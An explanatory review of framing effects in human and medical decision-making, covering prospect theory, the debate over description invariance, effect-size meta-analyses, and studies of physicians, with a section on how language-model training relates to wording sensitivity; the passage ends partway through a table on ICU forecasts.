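# Framing effects in language models and human experts: does scale make decisions independent of wording?

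## What is a framing effect?

A framing effect is a change in judgment or choice caused by describing the same facts differently. The best-known example is a problem about an epidemic. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs for fighting it. One group read the outcomes as lives saved (a gain frame), and another group read them as deaths (a loss frame).

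| Frame | Sure program | Gamble | Chose sure program | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (152 people) | A: "200 people will be saved" | B: 1/3 probability of saving all 600, 2/3 probability of saving no one | 72% | 28% |
| Loss (155 people) | C: "400 people will die" | D: 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 probability that all 600 die | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, so programs A and C are the same. Saving all 600 means that nobody dies, and this has a probability of one third in both versions, so B and D are also the same. The sure program and the gamble have the same expected outcome, because the gamble gives 1/3 × 600 = 200 expected survivors and 2/3 × 600 = 400 expected deaths.

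Support for the sure program nevertheless fell from 72% in the gain frame to 22% in the loss frame. The framing gap is the percentage choosing an option under one frame minus the percentage choosing it under the other, which here is 50 percentage points. Each student saw only one version, so the experiment could not show that any individual chose inconsistently. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen the sure program in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame. Tversky and Kahneman reported the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

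Neither answer is wrong on its own. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, lets people value outcomes as they like, and a cautious person may well prefer 200 certain survivors to a one-in-three chance of 600. But the theory rules out changing one's choice when only the wording changes. Tversky and Kahneman later stated this rule in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*: "the preference between options should be independent of their description" (quoted in Kühberger, 2023, *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*).

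Description invariance requires that if two texts present the same options, with the same outcomes and probabilities, a person who prefers an option in one text also prefers it in the other. It does not determine which option is better, so a person who always gambles satisfies it, as does a person who always picks the worse program. Whether every violation is a mistake is disputed.

### Prospect theory

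Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their 1979 model of how people actually choose under risk. In expected utility theory, a person values final states, such as the number of people alive at the end. In prospect theory, people value changes from a reference point, an outcome they treat as neutral, and the wording of a problem can move that point. People who read "200 people will be saved" tend to compare the outcome with 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, whereas those who read "400 people will die" tend to start from everyone being alive, so each death is a loss.

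A value function, v, then turns gains and losses into subjective value. Kühberger gives the version that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992:

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses (x < 0)

The median estimates were α = β = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. Because the exponents are below 1, each further unit counts for less than the one before, so the step from $10 to $20 feels larger than the step from $110 to $120. The factor λ makes a loss weigh more than a gain of the same size, which economists call loss aversion.

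The reversal follows if we put the lives from the disease problem into the formula. Over gains, v(200) is about 106 and one third of v(600) is about 93, so the sure program has the higher value. Over losses, v(−400) is about −439 and two thirds of v(−600) is about −418, so the gamble is less bad. The reversal comes from the curvature of the function. It would hold without any loss aversion, because λ multiplies both sides of the loss comparison and cancels out. These figures use the plain probabilities, which the full theory replaces with decision weights. The weights exaggerate small probabilities and shrink moderate and large ones, and in the disease problem the shrinking favors the same choices.

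The pattern also appears with money, where it can leave people worse off. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 respondents two decisions to make together. In one, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the other, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Both of these choices were made by 73% of respondents, and together they give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When another group was shown the combined options, every member chose the better one.

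Prospect theory remains the leading explanation, but it has gaps. Taken literally, it predicts that everyone will take the sure gain and everyone will gamble over the loss, but about a quarter of the original respondents did otherwise in each frame. Kühberger points out that the theory has no model of error to predict how many exceptions to expect. The theory also applies only where there is risk, but shoppers may well judge ground beef differently when the label reads "80% lean" rather than "20% fat", even though nothing about the beef is uncertain.

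### Three types of framing

*All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) distinguishes three types of framing. Attribute framing describes one property of one thing in positive or negative terms, as the beef label does. Risky-choice framing describes a choice between options that differ in risk, and the disease problem is the standard example. Goal framing stresses either what people gain by acting or what they lose by failing to act. *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety* (2022) reports an experiment on goal framing with 15,929 people in 84 countries. The gain message was that people who follow the recommended precautions can protect themselves and others, and the loss message was that people who do not follow them can endanger themselves and others.

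The two health messages are not equivalent, because saying that a precaution protects people who take it does not strictly imply that people who skip it are in danger. The typology therefore does not settle how closely two descriptions match, which matters more for judging consistency.

### Strict equivalence and retelling

Two descriptions are strictly equivalent if each follows from the other by logic or arithmetic. In medicine, "90% of patients survive this operation" and "10% of patients die from it" are equivalent if both refer to the same patients over the same period. In law, not allowing something is equivalent to forbidding it. A 1941 American survey asked some respondents whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) recounts that 62% of the first group opposed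 allowing the speeches, but only 46% of the second group supported forbidding them.

A fact-preserving retelling is a looser relation, in which a new account keeps the stated facts but changes the tone, order, emphasis or vividness. For example, two referral letters might report the same patient's symptoms and test results, but one opens with the chest pain and ends with the normal heart tracing, while the other reverses the order. Similarly, two summaries of a road accident might give a court the same agreed facts, but one recounts the events in chronological order, while the other opens with the cyclist's injuries and dwells on them.

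A changed answer shows sensitivity to presentation, but it is weaker evidence of inconsistency when a case has been retold than when a figure has been restated in an equivalent form. Anyone can check that 90% survival and 10% mortality are equivalent, so a doctor who recommends the operation under only one description has violated description invariance. With a retelling, someone has to judge that nothing of substance has changed, and that judgment can be wrong. If the first letter calls the pain "severe" and the second calls it "crushing", a physician may reasonably treat the change as a clinical clue. A reader can also infer from the order and emphasis what the writer thought important.

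Communication researchers make a related distinction between equivalency framing and emphasis framing, which highlights some considerations over others. For instance, emphasis framing can present government aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a spending problem. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007 in which about 60% studied emphasis and only about 20% studied equivalency. Much framing research therefore has little bearing on description invariance. A fact-preserving retelling is stricter than most emphasis frames because it must keep every stated fact, but it is still a form of emphasis framing.

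Some pairs don't fit clearly into either category. Tversky and Kahneman mention a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found it less attractive when it was described as effective in half of all cases than when it was described as fully effective against one of two equally likely virus strains. The probabilities are the same, but the second description adds a fact about strains.

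In the disease problem, the option "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested how much this omission matters with 1,697 American adults, each of whom answered four problems about disease, crops, money or wildlife. With the usual wording, people took the gamble in 23.8% of choices in the gain frame and 47.5% in the loss frame. When both the good and the bad outcomes of each option were spelled out, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. Complete descriptions cut the gap from about 24 points to 10, whereas earlier studies, most of them much smaller, had typically found that they eliminated it. Much of the classic effect, but not all of it, seems to depend on what the wording leaves out.

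### How large the effect is in ordinary people

Psychologists usually report the size of the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. A d of 0.60 is roughly equivalent to raising the share of people who choose an option from 36% to 64%. Kühberger's first meta-analysis, from 1998, pooled well over 200 results from about 30,000 participants and found d = 0.31. In 2018 Steiger and Kühberger repeated and extended the analysis, corrected for publication bias (the tendency of journals to print only significant results), and found d = 0.52. Kühberger concludes that publication bias has not inflated the effect. That may be right, but because the second analysis was also extended, comparing the two results does not show what the correction alone did.

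The Many Labs project provides better evidence on this point. Klein and colleagues ran the disease problem and other classic experiments on 6,344 people in 36 samples. They counted every sample, whatever its result, so selective publication could not distort the overall estimate. Kühberger puts the project's framing effect at d = 0.60. Across the project's experiments, results showed little systematic difference between laboratory and online participants, or between samples from the United States and elsewhere.

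A 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies with problems like the original found that 63% of people chose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss, a gap of 22 points. DeKay's standard wording produced almost the same result. The gap in ordinary people is therefore a little under half of the 50 points that Tversky and Kahneman first reported, and the smaller figure is a sensible baseline for experts and language models.

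The size of the framing effect varies between studies and countries. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 88,181 people in 47 countries and found a larger effect than Many Labs had, with substantial differences between nations. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, found a gap of only about 5 points among 1,000 Americans, which was not statistically significant. Gaines rewrote the problem as a decision about reopening a state and repeated the total of 600 beside the sure gain, which made the arithmetic easier to see. Most of the 11 other pandemic results that Gaines collected showed a clear effect.

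The other types of framing are less well documented. Kühberger reports effects of about d = 0.10 for goal framing in persuasive messages. One meta-analysis of attribute framing of food found a strong effect on attitudes (0.82) but almost none on what people intended to do (0.05). McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments on moral judgments, with 49,564 participants, and found a moderate effect of 0.50.

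### Language models and the meanings of scale

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It writes an answer by selecting one, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. The computation depends on numbers called parameters, and large models have many billions of them. During pretraining, the first phase of building a model, an algorithm gradually adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next fragment more accurately across an enormous collection of text.

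This procedure doesn't guarantee description invariance. "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" are different inputs, and they can lead to different answers unless the model happens to have learned in training to treat them as equivalent. Most of the training text was also written by people, who show framing effects themselves.

A pretrained model continues texts but does not reliably follow requests, so developers train it further. In instruction tuning, they show the model many requests with good responses, and training adjusts its parameters to make such responses more likely. In learning from human preferences, people mark the best of two or more answers to the same request, and further training favors the kind of answer they chose. People do not necessarily prefer consistent answers. Reasoning training has the model write out long intermediate work before it answers, and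 rewards it mainly where the final answer can be checked, as in mathematics or programming. A conversational model has had the first two kinds of training and answers without a long reasoning stage, while a reasoning model has also had the third.

People often say that a model has "scaled up" when they mean one of three things. In the narrow sense, scale is size, meaning the number of parameters and the amount of computation used in training. People may also mean that the model belongs to a newer generation. A newer model may be larger or smaller than its predecessor, and it usually differs in training data and tuning as well, so an improvement from one generation to the next cannot by itself be credited to size. The third meaning is that the model uses more computation to answer. The same model, with the same parameters, can write anywhere from ten to ten thousand words of reasoning before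 it decides.

The effects of model size and reasoning time need separate comparisons. To isolate size, a researcher would compare small and large models from one family that share their data and training method. To isolate reasoning time, the researcher would use a single model and vary only how long it works on the problem before answering. Comparing last year's conversational model with this year's reasoning model can't isolate either effect, because all these factors change at once.

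## Is it always a mistake to answer equivalent descriptions differently?

Most decision theorists hold that answering equivalent descriptions differently is always a mistake. Their critics disagree with them, and partly with one another, about what makes two descriptions equivalent.

### The case for invariance

Tversky and Kahneman ranked the assumptions behind expected utility theory by how hard they are to give up. Many theorists have abandoned cancellation, the rule that a choice should depend only on the circumstances in which the options have different outcomes. Transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C, is open to question. Tversky and Kahneman considered dominance and invariance essential. Dominance is the rule that people should take an option that is never worse than its rival and sometimes better. Invariance is the rule that different descriptions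 of the same choice should lead to the same decision. Theorists seldom state invariance as an assumption because their notation builds it in. They write a gamble as a list of outcomes and probabilities, so two descriptions of the same gamble become the same list. The economist Kenneth Arrow called this principle extensionality. In logic, the extension of an expression is whatever it refers to, so an extensional choice depends on the outcomes themselves, regardless of wording.

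It is also a practical problem if wording moves choices, because whoever picks the words then has some control over the outcome without changing a fact or giving a reason. In the disease problem, an official could turn minority support for the sure program into a large majority by writing about the people saved. Speakers seem able to use this control. Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* describes an experiment in which participants read full descriptions of both programs and then had to persuade a listener to choose one. Those who had to argue for the sure program were more likely to word the options as lives saved than those who had to argue for the gamble.

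Kahneman and Tversky added that people who catch themselves giving conflicting answers wish they had been consistent. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, object that the evidence for this was anecdotal. They cite a 1993 study in which Frisch asked people who had shown the effect whether the two versions of the disease problem should be treated the same. In one experiment 69% said yes, and in another only 47%. McKenzie and colleagues also had people rate ground beef labeled "85% lean" and "15% fat", and 45% rated it differently under the two labels. After reading one argument for invariance and one against it, only 2% of participants changed their ratings. These results suggest that many people don't accept invariance even on reflection. This doesn't refute the principle, since people can be attached to a mistake, but its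 defenders need an argument that doesn't depend on most people accepting it.

### What a choice of words reveals

"Half full" and "half empty" both accurately describe a four-ounce cup containing two ounces of water, but people do not choose between them at random. McKenzie and Nelson found in 2003 that speakers are more likely to say "half empty" if the cup was full before, and "half full" if it started out empty. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore correctly infer that the cup has probably lost some water. Sher and McKenzie later tested whether people use this regularity. They gave each participant a full cup and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one into the other and then place "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" at the edge of the table. Participants were more likely to choose the cup that had been full when asked for a half-empty one, and follow-up questions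 showed that they did not know what the experiment was testing.

The general argument needs only a little probability. Suppose a speaker can say "A" or "B", which are logically equivalent, and is more likely to say "A" when some background condition C holds:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

It follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, that

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

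The facts A and B support the same inferences. But the listener also knows which sentence the speaker said, and the fact that she said A is not equivalent to the fact that she said B.

Another of Sher and McKenzie's experiments provides numbers for the formula. Participants rolled a die with black and white sides six times and described the result. When each color had come up three times, 83% reported the number of black rolls if black was the rarer color on the die, but only 36% did if black was the more common one. A listener who starts out thinking black is equally likely to be the rarer or the more common color, and then hears "black three times out of six", should put the chance that black is rarer at 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If the speaker had reported the white rolls instead, the chance would be 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%.

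Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, proposed a stricter standard than logical equivalence, called information equivalence. Two frames are information equivalent if a listener can't infer anything relevant to the decision from which one the speaker used. On this view, only information-equivalent descriptions have to lead to the same decision.

Some framing effects do seem to come from such inferences. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Leong and others about a basketball player who "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots". People who read the "made" version valued the player more and tended to guess that typical players score less often. The experimenters then gave a new group these guesses along with both of the player's figures. The new group showed a similar difference in ratings without having seen either frame. In a second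 experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller effect, presumably because they knew what a normal shooting record looks like and didn't need to guess. They showed the usual effect when the question was about a medical treatment.

This is a good defense of many attribute frames, but it has limits. If people were only drawing inferences, they should stop reacting to a frame that the speaker had little freedom to choose. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested this in six experiments with 1,211 people. The framing effect shrank consistently when the speaker was a competitor, but only occasionally when the speaker's choice of frame was restricted. Evidently, people often keep reacting to wording that carries little information. The inference also justifies only the direction of a shift, not its size, so a listener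 can still overreact to a weak hint.

The defense is weakest for the disease problem. Both programs appear in the same frame, so it is hard to see why describing outcomes as lives saved would suggest that one is better than the other. Sher and McKenzie found that 81% of people who preferred the sure program described that program by the lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But these speakers could frame each option separately, and most gave the gamble a mixed description, unlike in the classic gain and loss versions. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has yet established an information account of risky-choice framing.

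### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

Another objection is that people read the figures in the sure options as minimums. Fisher (2020), in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, explains that if "200 people will be saved" means at least 200 will be, then anywhere from 200 to all 600 may live. If "400 people will die" means at least 400 will, then no more than 200 can live. On these readings, the sure program is a better prospect in the gain frame than in the loss frame, so choosing it only in the gain frame is not inconsistent.

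The psychologist David Mandel tested this reading in 2014. In an experiment with about 38 people in each condition, 58% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 26% in the loss frame, a gap of 32 percentage points. When he added the word "exactly" before the numbers, the figures were 59% and 43%, a gap of 16 points that was not statistically significant. In another experiment, only participants who said they had understood the numbers as minimums showed a framing effect.

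Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the procedure with about 98 people in each condition and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly". They also pointed out that the drop from 32 points to 16 in Mandel's experiment was not statistically significant, so the experiment had not shown that the word made a difference. When their colleague Uri Simonsohn gave the "exactly" version to 250 students over two years of classes, 63% chose to save 200 people for certain, but only 25% chose to let 400 die.

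Later evidence supports the same conclusion. DeKay used complete descriptions that ruled out "at least", and the gap shrank but remained. McKenzie and colleagues add that the minimum reading is implausible for gambles over money, which show the same pattern of choices. Fisher argues that even if people do read the numbers as minimums, this excuses their choices only if the words really mean that in context. If they don't, the misreading explains the choices, but they are still mistakes. Readers of the original problem are told to assume that the figures are the "exact" scientific estimates, which makes the excuse harder to accept. The minimum reading probably accounts for some people's answers to the usual wording, but it can't account for the whole effect.

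### Is logic the right standard?

In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer denies that logical equivalence is a general norm of rational behavior. His example is a heart patient who asks about an operation. The doctor can answer that 90% of patients are alive after five years, or that 10% are dead. Neither figure is enough for a decision, because the patient also needs to know how many survive without surgery. The doctor's wording is a clue to that number. In McKenzie and Nelson's experiments, between 80% and 94% of speakers chose the survival frame when fewer patients survived without the treatment than with it, and they chose it less often when more did. Gigerenzer concludes that responding to the frame shows social intelligence. He also cites a review of hundreds of framing studies that found none in which the effect caused people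 a real loss of health or wealth.

The example is persuasive, but it depends on a doctor having chosen the words. Otherwise, it gives the patient no reason to treat the two figures differently. It therefore counts against logical equivalence as a sufficient test of whether answers should match, but not against information equivalence. Gigerenzer accepts that his analysis does not cover every framing effect. The lack of demonstrated harm is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since most framing experiments use hypothetical choices and could not have detected harm.

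Invariance is persuasive partly because theorists assume that one option is usually best for a given person, so anyone who switches must be wrong at least once. McKenzie and colleagues reply that people's values are often too imprecise for this. Suppose someone choosing a flat thinks quiet matters between two and three times as much as light. A flat that scores 5 for quiet and 5 for light is better than one that scores 4 and 6, whatever the exact weight. Compared with a flat that scores 4 and 7.5, it is better if quiet matters three times as much as light and worse if quiet matters twice as much. This person's values do not rank those last two flats, so choosing one on Monday and the other on Tuesday need not be a mistake.

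The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects on related grounds. He argues that when two values conflict, a rational person should be able to look at the choice from each side. Sartre's student, for example, is torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother. The choice can be described as a duty to country or as a duty to family, and his leaning may reasonably shift with the description until he has settled the conflict. Bermúdez applies this argument to self-control, fairness and cooperation, but not to simple risky choices like the disease problem.

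These arguments show that neither answer need be wrong on its own. McKenzie and colleagues concede that the two answers together can still leave people worse off, as in the pair of money decisions that left most of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents $10 worse off. The defense also fits people choosing for themselves better than it fits advisers. If two patients have the same condition and prospects, but only one is sent for surgery because a clerk typed "survival" in one case and "mortality" in the other, each recommendation may be defensible, but the clerk's wording doesn't justify treating the patients differently. An adviser who finds the options evenly balanced can tell both patients so.

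### Two surgeons and a test

Suppose a patient who doesn't know the usual risks asks about an operation. One surgeon would answer "10% die" and another "90% live", describing the same patients over the same period. Suppose surgeons use the mortality wording 60% of the time when an operation is riskier than the alternatives and 20% of the time when it is safer. These numbers are invented, but the direction matches the experiments. If the patient starts at even odds, hearing "10% die" should raise the probability that the operation is the riskier choice to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. Hearing "90% live" should lower it to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or about 33%. The patient may therefore reasonably hesitate after hearing "10% die" and agree after hearing "90% live".

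If the sentence comes from a hospital form that reports mortality for every operation, good or bad, the wording carries no information about this one, and the probability stays at 50%. The same is true if a computer picks the wording at random. A patient who already knows the survival rate without surgery also has no such reason to answer differently, because the surgeon's hint about that rate adds nothing new.

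This gives a test for judging a changed answer. It is an error if both of these conditions hold:

- Something unrelated to the case, such as a random draw or a fixed template, determined the frame.
- The description gives complete and exact quantities, so that nobody has to guess what happens to the people it leaves out.

The error is the difference between the answers, and the test does not show which answer was better or who is to blame. People in an experiment rarely know that their wording is random, and they may be making an inference that works well in ordinary conversation. But their answers still depend on that random wording instead of the facts, which is what matters to anyone relying on those answers. A changed answer is weaker evidence of error when only one condition holds, as in much of the research on judges, where the versions of a case are often not strictly equivalent.

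### How far the excuse extends to language models

Language models learn from text whose writers chose their words for reasons. If writers tend to report deaths when they think poorly of an operation, training a model to predict their text should push it to link the two. If a surgeon then types a question in her own words and mentions that 10% of patients die, a model that treats this as a mild sign of doubt could be making the same sound inference as the listener who hears "half empty".

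But the excuse applies less often to a model than to a patient. In a typical experiment a program swaps one phrase for another, and in a hospital a template or database field may do the same, so the wording doesn't reflect anyone's opinion. Even when the surgeon chooses the words, they reveal only her own view. A patient can learn from that, but a surgeon who asks a model for a second opinion gains nothing if it repeats her own doubts. A model whose training text included the surgical literature may also have learned the usual death rates, in which case it should need the hint no more than the basketball experts did.

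A model might also answer equivalent descriptions differently because its training text records decisions that people made under the influence of frames. It could reproduce those habits without inferring anything about the speaker. The two explanations predict different results when the prompt gives both the survival and mortality figures, includes the rate without surgery, and states that the wording was chosen at random. A model making a sensible inference should then stop responding to the frame, though one copying a habit might not. If the answer still changes with the frame, what the model has learned about how people choose words doesn't justify the change.

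## How much does wording move doctors?

In the best-known test of framing in medicine, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (*On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, 1982) asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with various chronic conditions to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some groups read how many patients out of 100 were alive at each point in time, and others read how many had died.

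| Stage | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

The survival version gave only the "alive" columns, and the mortality version gave only the "dead" columns. Each pair adds up to 100, so the two versions are equivalent. In both, 10 more people die in the short run with surgery, but 12 more are alive after five years.

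Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of all respondents preferred radiation when given the survival figures and 44% when given the mortality figures. Support for surgery therefore fell from 82% to 56%, a gap of 26 points. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, put overall support for surgery at 75% and 58%, a gap of 17 points. The experiment also varied other things, such as whether people knew which treatment was which, so the two pairs of figures probably cover different sets of answers.

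The gap was larger among the physicians. According to *Puzzle*, a Statistics.com item that gives only the table's first-month figures, 84% of them chose surgery in the survival frame and 50% in the mortality frame. Tversky and Kahneman write that the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or business students trained in statistics than among the patients.

These answers are hard to excuse as inferences from the speaker's wording, because the experimenters chose the frame and the table covered both treatments.

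The survival frame made people more willing to accept surgery, the option with the immediate risk, whereas the gain frame in the disease problem made them cautious. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% seems a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%. Their value function, with its exponent of 0.88 and no loss aversion, gives the same result. Surgery's early disadvantage is worth about 5.1 units when counted in survivors (100 against 90) and 7.6 when counted in deaths (0 against 10). Its advantage after five years is worth about 7.1 units in survivors and 6.3 in deaths. The early risk therefore outweighs the later benefit only in the mortality frame. This calculation leaves out the one-year figures, which also favor radiation more strongly when counted in deaths.

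### Did people misread the table?

Macchi and Zulato offer a simpler explanation, that many people get the arithmetic wrong. The 32 deaths by the end of one year include the 10 during treatment, and the 66 by the end of five years include those 32. A reader who takes each number as new deaths will count 108 (10 + 32 + 66) among 100 surgery patients and 101 among 100 radiation patients. The survival figures are harder to misread, because anyone alive after five years was also alive after one.

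They first repeated the original experiment with 150 students in Milan, a third of whom were studying medicine. Surgery accounted for 81% of the choices in the survival frame and 20% in the mortality frame, and the effect was clear among the medical students too. Several students said that the deaths added up to more than 100.

In a second experiment, with 180 students, half read a version that said "22 more" would die by one year and "34 more" by five years. Among them, support for surgery was 73% in the survival frame and 71% in the mortality frame, compared with 64% and 22% with the original wording. A third experiment gave 430 people only mortality figures. About half of those who read the original wording said the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11% of those who read either of two clearer versions. Nearly half of those who chose radiation after reading the original wording said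 they did so for its long-term results, which are worse than surgery's.

Confusion about running totals may therefore explain a good part of the famous result. The two tables are still equivalent, and a doctor who misreads one will still give different advice, but the remedy would be a clearer table rather than a better sense of risk. The evidence that clearer wording removes the effect completely is weaker. Only about 45 students read each version in the second experiment, too few to rule out a remaining gap of up to about 20 points. Macchi and Zulato also mention two earlier studies that listed the deaths in each interval separately, only one of which found a framing effect.

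### Simpler questions

Researchers in Geneva tested doctors on figures that need no adding up. They mailed all the practicing doctors in the canton a description of an imaginary trial in which a new drug saved more lives than an old one but caused more digestive side effects. They randomly varied how they described the benefit and asked how the two drugs compared. More than 1,400 doctors answered. The researchers had earlier put nearly the same question to 1,121 people who had recently left hospital.

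| Description of the benefit | Doctors who rated the new drug better | Patients who rated the new drug better |
|---|---|---|
| 96% survive, against 94% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| 4% die, against 6% | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Mortality falls by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All three | 69.8% | 71.2% |

The first two descriptions are strictly equivalent, yet the gap between them was 16.5 points for doctors and 15.1 for patients. The researchers had expected doctors to be less affected, since a doctor should easily work out how many patients died from how many survived. The difference between the two groups was not significant. Doctors who saw all three descriptions answered much like those who saw only the death rates. If the fullest description is the standard, doctors underrated the drug when they saw only the survival rates but did not overrate it when they saw only the death rates.

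A smaller American survey found gaps of similar size, though only 159 of the 5,000 general internists who received it completed it, so those who answered may not be typical. When a case about preventive breast removal used mortality figures, 63.7% recommended the operation, compared with 45.8% when it used survival figures. In a choice between two drugs that lower the risk of breast cancer, 41.7% preferred raloxifene to tamoxifen when the case presented the effects as gains, and 26.6% did when it presented them as losses. When doctors saw a woman's risk of cervical cancer as a frequency, 79.3% wanted her next smear test within two years, compared with 62.5% when they saw it as a percentage. Only about 80 doctors read each version, so these gaps are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 33 points.

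Doctors usually advise other people, whereas the participants in the lung-cancer study chose for themselves. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2013) compared the two roles among 404 first-year medical students in China. The students rated their preference from 1 (certainly radiation) to 6 (certainly surgery). When they advised a patient, their ratings averaged 3.41 in the survival frame and 2.16 in the mortality frame. When they chose for themselves, the averages were 2.64 and 2.28, which did not differ significantly. This suggests that studies of doctors' own choices do not necessarily exaggerate the effect of wording on their advice. But first-year students know little more medicine than patients do, and the evidence for a difference between the two roles was borderline.

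Some tests on doctors have found no framing effect. *Human decision-making in medicine*, a dissertation, reports that physicians choosing a treatment showed the usual framing effect when the patients had hemophilia, but none when the patients were intravenous drug users. By 1999 researchers had published a dozen randomized trials of framing on doctors' opinions or intentions, only four of which compared gain and loss wording. In this literature, factors such as a treatment's cost, its risk of harm and doctors' existing opinions of it easily weakened or even cancelled the effect.

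### Relative and absolute risk

Telling doctors that the new drug cut mortality by a third produced the largest shift in the Geneva survey. Nearly 94% of them rated the drug better, compared with 52% of those who saw survival rates. The 42-point difference is not between strictly equivalent descriptions, because "a third" leaves out the actual rates, which the other versions include.

Suppose the risk of death is p₀ with the old drug and p₁ with the new one. The absolute risk reduction is the difference between them, and the relative risk reduction is that difference as a share of the original risk:

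absolute reduction = p₀ − p₁

relative reduction = (p₀ − p₁) / p₀

The absolute reduction therefore equals the relative reduction multiplied by the baseline risk, p₀, so converting one into the other requires knowing p₀. Another common format is the number needed to treat, the number of patients who must take the drug to prevent one death. It equals 1 divided by the absolute reduction.

| Risk with old drug | Risk with new drug | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Number needed to treat |
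|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | One third | 20 points | 5 |
| 6% | 4% | One third | 2 points | 50 |
| 0.6% | 0.4% | One third | 0.2 points | 500 |

All three drugs cut mortality by a third, but a doctor could reasonably accept unpleasant side effects for the first and refuse them for the last. The Geneva doctors read that the drug treated HIV infection, so some who saw only the relative figure may have assumed a death rate well above 6%. That would be a wrong guess about a missing number rather than an inconsistent response to the same information. A relative figure also depends on which outcome it describes. When deaths fall from 6% to 4%, mortality drops by 33%, but survival rises by about 2%.

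If the baseline risk is stated, relative and absolute reductions convey the same information, so doctors have no good reason to respond to them differently. *Communicating clinical trial outcomes* gives the example of a risk that falls from 10% to 5%, which is a relative reduction of 50% and an absolute reduction of 5 percentage points.

Relative figures tend to make treatments look better. A meta-analysis of 31 experiments with patients and health professionals found higher ratings for treatments described this way. In *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2011) similarly concluded that people may see relative reductions as larger and are more likely to be persuaded by them. They were unsure whether such figures help people choose in line with their own values, and warned that the figures could mislead. This is a good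 reason to give doctors the baseline risk. But studies that omit it can't show how inconsistent doctors are, so their large effects shouldn't be included in a benchmark for description invariance.

### Real patients

Nearly all of this evidence comes from imaginary cases. None of the dozen trials published by 1999 examined actual clinical practice, and Akl and colleagues found no comparison of risk formats that measured behavior. Their companion review, *Framing of the health information message in either negative or positive words*, searched through 2007 for studies of health professionals as well as the public, but all 16,342 participants in its 35 studies were members of the public. The wording had little if any consistent effect on their behavior, though only one study measured behavior after the kind of rewording that turns a survival rate into a mortality rate.

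In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, Siminoff and Fetting studied how 100 breast cancer patients and their physicians decided on further treatment. They expected patients to choose more aggressive, nonstandard treatment when doctors framed the outcomes negatively, but found no significant association. This is some evidence that framing matters less in a real consultation, where patients can ask questions and doctors can explain the figures. But the researchers did not assign the frames at random. Doctors may well choose different words for frightened patients than for calm ones, which could hide an effect or create a false one. The study also provides more evidence about how patients respond to doctors' wording than about how doctors respond to wording themselves.

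Carneiro, Crozatti and colleagues (2022) assigned the wording at random in *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers*. They collected forecasts for 118 patients in an intensive care unit in São Paulo, 45 of whom later died in the hospital. For each patient, they asked a resident, a fellow (a doctor in specialist training), a senior physician and a relative to estimate either the patient's chance of surviving or the chance of dying.

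They scored the forecasts by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had received a worse forecast than a randomly chosen survivor. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Forecaster | Asked about survival | Asked about death |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Residents | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Fellows | 0.80 | 0.80 |
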